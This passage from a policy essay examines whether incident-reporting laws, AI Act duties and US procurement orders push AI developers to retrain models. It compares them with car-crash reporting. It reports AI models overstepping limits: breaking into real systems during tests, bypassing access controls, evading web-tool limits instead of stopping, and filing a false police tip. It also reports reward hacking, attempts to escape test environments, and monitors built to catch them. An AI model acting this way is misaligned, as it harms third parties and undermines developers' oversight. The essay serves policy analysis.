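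5. **Retraining:** the provider trains the model on the new material.
6. **Checking:** testers try the original question and many variations on the new version, with the filters off.

Providers often miss harm because it happens where they can't see it. Even when they diagnose a problem, they tend not to retrain the model, because a filter that blocks the reported answer meets the immediate need and retraining has to compete with other work.

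The last step, checking that retraining fixed the fault, is hard when the fault is rare. If a fault appears in one run in 10,000, an unrepaired model has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 test runs without showing it. Testers need about 30,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. If the fault appears in one run in five, 14 clean runs bring it below 5%.

### Crash reports for automated cars

Automated driving is the closest working example, because companies train much of the software that recognises objects and predicts their movements, though they often combine it with hand-written rules. In June 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes. The order covers systems that drive by themselves and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was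 on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone or set off an airbag. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a towed car, and set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated vehicles. A fall in reports after that date is therefore poor evidence that the software improved.

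NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after several cars using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The recall update added alerts and checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and could suspend a driver who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It changed how the car supervised the driver, but the recall did not require Tesla to retrain the software that steered the car. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had also crashed. Tesla had a data link to every car but still missed many crashes. NHTSA had found that the company learned of them mainly when an airbag or similar equipment deployed, which happens in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

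Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave NHTSA an incomplete report of a crash in October 2023. Another driver's car had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The company's written report left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country. It also recalled 950 cars for a software update that would keep a car still after this kind of collision. The recall notice describes the new behaviour but doesn't mention retraining. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case, admitted that it had filed a false report.

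Waymo's robotaxis were illegally passing stopped school buses, but the reporting order didn't reveal the fault because they hadn't hit anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta, and the school district in Austin, Texas, supplied many more cases from cameras on its buses. Waymo updated its software in November and formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. It refused the district's request to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses.

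The Austin district recorded further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation. *Wired* reported that the district had also arranged a session where Waymo could record its buses and their signals. That session is the closest thing to new training material in the three cases, but the violations continued. The district knew they had continued only because its cameras kept recording after the recall.

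None of the public recall notices shows that a company retrained a model. The notices describe how a car will behave, which is what a safety regulator needs to know, but a company can produce that behaviour with either trained software or a written rule.

### What AI developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a narrower category, the critical safety incident.

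| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
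| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

None of the three rules requires retraining, but the Code requires more follow-up than the American laws. Its signatories must analyse an incident's root cause, describe their response, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A California report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies.

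The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect one. A developer that searches its records carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't search them.

Nobody outside the authorities can count the reports filed so far. SB 53 keeps them out of public records, and the state's first anonymous summary isn't due until 2027. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. The public can see only what developers publish themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has described four break-ins and, in October, several categories of less serious behaviour. A company's total depends partly on how hard it looked for problems, so readers can't use these numbers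 to rank companies by safety.

### A false tip and an 81-day delay

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search for incidents that the company began in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

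That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some tests in which the model could reach the internet. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found no other incident as serious. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, far longer than any legal reporting deadline would have been.

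Anthropic then looked for milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a fee or access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and describes their real-world effect as minimal.

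In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it on October 7, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They called the delay, which they put at two months, unacceptable.

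The false tip probably didn't trigger any of the reporting duties. It caused none of the harms listed in the EU Code. California's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so it may also fall below the computing threshold in SB 53. New York's law isn't in force yet. Anthropic presents the report as part of a voluntary effort to publish more about its models' behaviour. It is less clear whether the break-ins had to be reported under European law.

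### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's immediate response to the October cases was to switch off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic says those tools blocked every case in its report. That result is a useful check on the tools, but it doesn't show that a model has become less likely to attempt the same actions.

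Fortune reports that Anthropic was also modifying its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task as instructed and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A filter can block one such workaround, but training could teach the model to stop and report the problem.

According to the August account, Anthropic responded to the break-ins by pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model earns rewards, for several weeks. It added a classifier to detect attempts to escape, and modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them.

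Anthropic had found related faults before any of these incidents became public:

- **February:** it discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview because the model was learning to win rewards without doing the assigned task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one.
- **April:** it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. During that time staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable rewards, and reinstated them only after repairs.

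These changes affected training, but no deployment rule is known to have prompted them. Anthropic's own monitoring led to the February and April work. The summer changes followed a voluntary search that began with another company's disclosure. Anthropic may also have wanted to reassure customers and the government.

An experiment supports part of Anthropic's diagnosis. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that previous models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Training on faulty environments can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic only suspects that it contributed to the actual break-ins and doesn't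 believe it was the sole cause.

Another possible explanation is that the models thought they were in a simulation, as their instructions had stated. If so, clearer instructions might have fixed the problem. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have fixed that model.

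There is less evidence about whether the training changes worked. As Rijo points out, the October report omits how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed and how often the behaviour occurred. Without a rate, nobody outside Anthropic can compare an old model with a new one. American crash reports have a similar weakness, because they don't include the distance each company's cars have driven.

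AISI, the British testing institute, reported in August that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, and Anthropic's filters were off. Repeating the test on a retrained model and comparing the results could reveal a large improvement within a few dozen runs, but the testers would need a safe imitation of the internet, which the model might recognise as fake.

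### What other developers can learn

Confidentiality has some advantages. A company may report more candidly if the report won't appear in the news, and a public account of a security flaw can help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of most affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

But the summer of 2026 showed that developers can learn from one another's public reports. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins that had happened months earlier. Anthropic also used details OpenAI had published to build some of the simulations in its experiment. It has since released a transcript of one of its own incidents for other researchers to study.

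Confidential reports to the AI Office or California can't lead other developers to retrain their models unless officials share the technical details with them. California's yearly summaries will combine and anonymise the incidents, so they may show which kinds are common but are unlikely to contain enough detail for an engineer to recreate one. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports but lets companies request that parts stay confidential, and Tesla has often withheld its descriptions of what happened. An AI regulator could remove names and details of any unpatched security flaws, then send other developers the task, the model's actions and the suspected cause.

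## Can a government buyer set a model's values?

A developer can avoid a purchase condition by giving up the sale, but it can't opt out of a reporting law that covers it. However, a government can use purchase conditions to ask for things it might struggle to require by law, such as political neutrality in a model's answers. The United States has tried this since 2025. In 2026, the Pentagon also declared a supplier a security risk after the supplier refused to drop its own conditions.

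### One model or a government version

As with Europe's data rules, a developer would change its general model for a government buyer only if that cost less than making a separate version. But a government usually brings in much less money than the whole European market. A developer might earn $50 million a year in profit from a government and $4 billion from everyone else. If retraining the general model cut that other profit by more than 1.25%, the developer would lose more than the government contract was worth. It would then need a cheaper separate version or system prompt to make the sale worthwhile.

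Governments are more likely than most customers to get their own version of a model, because they often need separate hosting for security anyway. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, lets agencies run ChatGPT in their own Microsoft cloud, which changes where the model runs. Anthropic's Claude Gov also behaves differently. Anthropic said in June 2025 that it built these models for national security customers and that they refuse less often when working with classified material. The public can't use Claude Gov, so whatever training produced that difference didn't reach ordinary users. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the public also can't see how government versions perform in tests.

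Contract terms can keep training done for the government from reaching other customers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government exclusive use of any version that a company fine-tuned specifically for it. A developer could still change its general model independently and sell it to everyone.

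### The order on "unbiased" AI

President Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025 that applies to large language models bought by federal agencies. Under the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
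- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The word "developed" makes the condition apply to training as well. But the neutrality principle prohibits developers only from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments, so a slant a model absorbed from its training text may not violate it. Even an intentional judgment is allowed if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. A seller can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The order also requires the budget office to give sellers latitude in how they comply.

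On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also known as memorandum M-26-04. It requires agencies to request four things from every seller: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three.

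An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters and bias test results. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with another government's rules. An honest answer would help show whether European law had altered a model sold in America, but the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish what they learn. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

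Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must make the requirements material to the contract, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the seller then pays for taking the system out of service. The memorandum exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it, which gives developers another reason to prefer a system prompt they can later delete.

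### What agencies put in their contracts

The Department of Energy wrote the principles into a contract clause in spring 2026. Under its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a contractor must make sure that the system's default answers don't favour or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must also test for bias, recheck compliance every year and warn the department before making changes likely to affect neutrality.

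If the department finds repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must fix them at its own expense. The clause lists "configuration changes, additional training or tuning, and updated documentation" as possible remedies. For political bias, it mentions "model or configuration adjustments". Retraining is therefore one of several accepted remedies, and the contractor proposes which to use. If the fix fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause doesn't yet apply to the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

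These penalties are weak when the price is close to zero. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI's contract cost $1. Losing so little money would hardly matter to either company. They have more reason to care about later, larger contracts, or about government employees getting used to their products.

Hickok also criticises the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for requiring changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most of the main developers already had contracts. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing responses that made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of Holocaust deaths. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. If developers expect enforcement to depend on their relations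 with the administration, the written principles give them less reason to change a model.

Many agencies also buy AI through resellers, who can't retrain the models. OMB acknowledges that fixes then depend on whether the original developer cooperates. GSA's revised draft clause of June 2026 is meant to address this problem. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause's duties would pass down the supply chain to developers who may have no contract with the government. GSA published the draft to collect comments before deciding on further action.

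### Did the companies' own tests follow from the order?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months between the order and the memorandum. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 9, 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. An AI grader scored the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any political bias.

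The order probably didn't cause that improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after the order, which is too little time for a new round of training and testing. But OpenAI had some earlier warning, because a January 2025 presidential order had called for AI free of "ideological bias".

Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* on November 13, 2025, a week before OMB's guidance was originally due. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checked whether each model helped both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. A Claude model graded the responses, though GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time. Some models ran with their system prompts and others without, which may have affected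 the ranking.

Anthropic pursues neutrality by rewarding Claude in training for traits such as discussing politics without taking strong partisan stances, and by adding similar instructions to the system prompt. But it has trained models on such traits since early 2024 and has reported bias tests since February 2025, so both practices are older than the order. Only the latest system prompt and the automated version of the bias test are recent enough to be responses to it.

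Neither company mentions the order. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's publication in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and the timing suggests that the campaign encouraged both companies to publicise their work. Developers may also have influenced the government. A month after Anthropic described its paired requests, OMB gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of evidence that sellers could supply. A requirement modelled on tests that developers already run and do well on gives them little reason to retrain their models.

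### Independent measurements before and after

If the order had changed training, models released in 2026 should be more even-handed than those from mid-2025. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested successive models on matched topics from the left and right, such as gun control and gun rights, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. In a separate example that was not part of this comparison, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered narrower criticisms instead.

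The researchers scored each model on two measures. Sentiment consistency is high if the model uses a similar tone and framing for both sides, and helpfulness consistency is high if it gives substantive answers to both. The table shows the average of the two, and a higher score means less bias.

| Developer | Model from around the time of the order | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 64.7% | GPT-5.1: 52.1%; GPT-5.2: 43.0%; GPT-5.5: 57.2% |
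| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 44.4% | Opus 4.6: 48.3%; Opus 4.7: 51.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 50.5% | Grok 4.1 Fast: 67.5%; Grok 4.2: 60.1%; Grok 4.3: 48.4% |

Only Anthropic's latest model did better than its counterpart from 2025. OpenAI's score fell sharply, mostly because its answers were less helpful, and then partly recovered. All four companies had the same commercial reason to satisfy the order, so if the order had a strong effect, their scores should have moved in the same direction.

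Other tests also show continuing bias. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, and Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments in a June 2026 Washington Post test of chatbots, according to Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while more than 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers included both sides. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for balance, but Gemini's answers usually included both sides under the same limit.

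Even a clear shift to the right after July 2025 would not prove that the order caused it. Gizmodo describes an earlier study that found a rightward shift in newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which predate the order.

A single bias score can also hide a change. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which simulated users revealed their politics in small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on both sides, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Timoneda couldn't determine whether training, a system prompt or a filter caused that change. An agency that tested Grok without giving the user a political identity would probably have missed the change.

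Training can make a model more neutral, even though developers' models had not improved. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. They rewarded both balanced framing and helpfulness in one training run, because rewarding only framing would have taught the model to hedge or refuse, and rewarding only helpfulness would have taught it to argue whatever the user asked. The model's average score rose from 36.3% to 78.3%, higher than that of any commercial model they tested. A system prompt never matched the trained model's sentiment consistency. A buyer that tested framing this thoroughly might push developers to retrain their models, but agencies have mostly asked for documents and the sellers' own results.

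So far, no change in any model's training can be traced to the order. Its clearest effects are on contracts and paperwork, and it may have sped up the publication of bias tests.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, the seller, wanted conditions on how its model was used. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes" and, in February 2026, gave the company a deadline to agree. Anthropic refused. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the government then ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

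Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. He also warned that AI can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law hasn't caught up. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that the law, not a private supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

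The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts both the Pentagon's and military contractors' use of Claude. Anthropic challenged two parallel designations made under different laws, and the courts disagreed about the government's conduct. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

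The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13. The ruling still stood in mid-November, so at the start of December Anthropic had won against one designation and the other was still in force.

### Contract terms or trained behaviour?

The original disagreement was about contract terms, and changing those terms doesn't change the model's weights. If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to choose targets, the model would still refuse under a contract that allowed every lawful use.

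The security argument in court went further, because it concerned control of the model after the sale. A developer can influence a model by retraining it, rewriting its system prompt or cutting off access, and a promise about permitted uses doesn't remove those powers. The military might reasonably worry that an update would make a model refuse in the middle of an operation. But the same worry applies to any supplier that keeps control of its software, so it doesn't by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

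GSA's March draft for government contracts, which followed the break with Anthropic, stated that an AI system "must not refuse" a government request because of the seller's discretionary policies. It added that this did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". Gibson Dunn (2026) concluded that the draft would affect filters and other safeguards that operate while a model is answering. A seller would have had to switch those off for the government but could apparently have left trained refusals in place.

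The dispute was therefore mainly about contract terms and control. Trained behaviour mattered because it could prevent uses that the contract allowed. There is no public sign that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to retrain Claude, or that Anthropic retrained it because of the designation.

Anthropic's refusal also shows the limits of a buyer's influence. The company was willing to lose its Pentagon contract, which was signed in 2025 and worth up to $200 million. The government then acted as more than a customer. The designation made refusing more expensive by affecting Anthropic's sales to other companies, and some observers linked the dispute to the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June.

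### Using the same power to reward safety

A government can also offer incentives for safer models. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes that companies leading on safety get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Developers would also receive tax credits for safety research, and their customers would receive credits for using AI services with a safety certificate.

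The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, and the credit changed where they spent some of it. Arbel thinks AI developers need a similar incentive and cites OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team that later received only 1% to 2%. Such a credit could pay for work on training directly, without setting conditions on release.

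The tax credit for customers addresses the main weakness of government purchasing: the government accounts for a small share of a large developer's sales. Arbel suggests a credit of perhaps 10%. If private customers spent $10 billion a year on a developer's models, certification would save them up to $1 billion a year, which would give the developer a strong reason to improve its general model. But the government would lose the same amount in tax revenue, so the scheme would cost more than Arbel suggests.

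The result would then depend on what the certificate requires. Arbel's proposed criteria include resistance to attacks and to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Developers can partly meet the first criterion with filters, but the second would require changes to training, as well as tests for deception, which are still unreliable. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability, so a developer could earn the credit by building a more capable model.

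A government buyer can reward safety, but it can also demand less of it, as GSA's March draft did by restricting refusals. It can promote its own politics too. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the executive order defines bias partly by the government's own position on contested issues such as DEI. China's content rules go much further because they cover the whole public market, but both governments have used neutral-sounding standards to favour particular views.

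Objections from industry changed the American terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft dropped the licence for "any lawful" purpose and the reference to DEI. It also required GSA to give a seller written notice, the basis for its decision and a chance to fix the problem before charging the seller for removing a system. The March draft had let the government judge models with benchmarks it did not have to disclose. Secret tests are harder for developers to train towards, but they also make it harder to tell whether officials are measuring bias or punishing a company they dislike.
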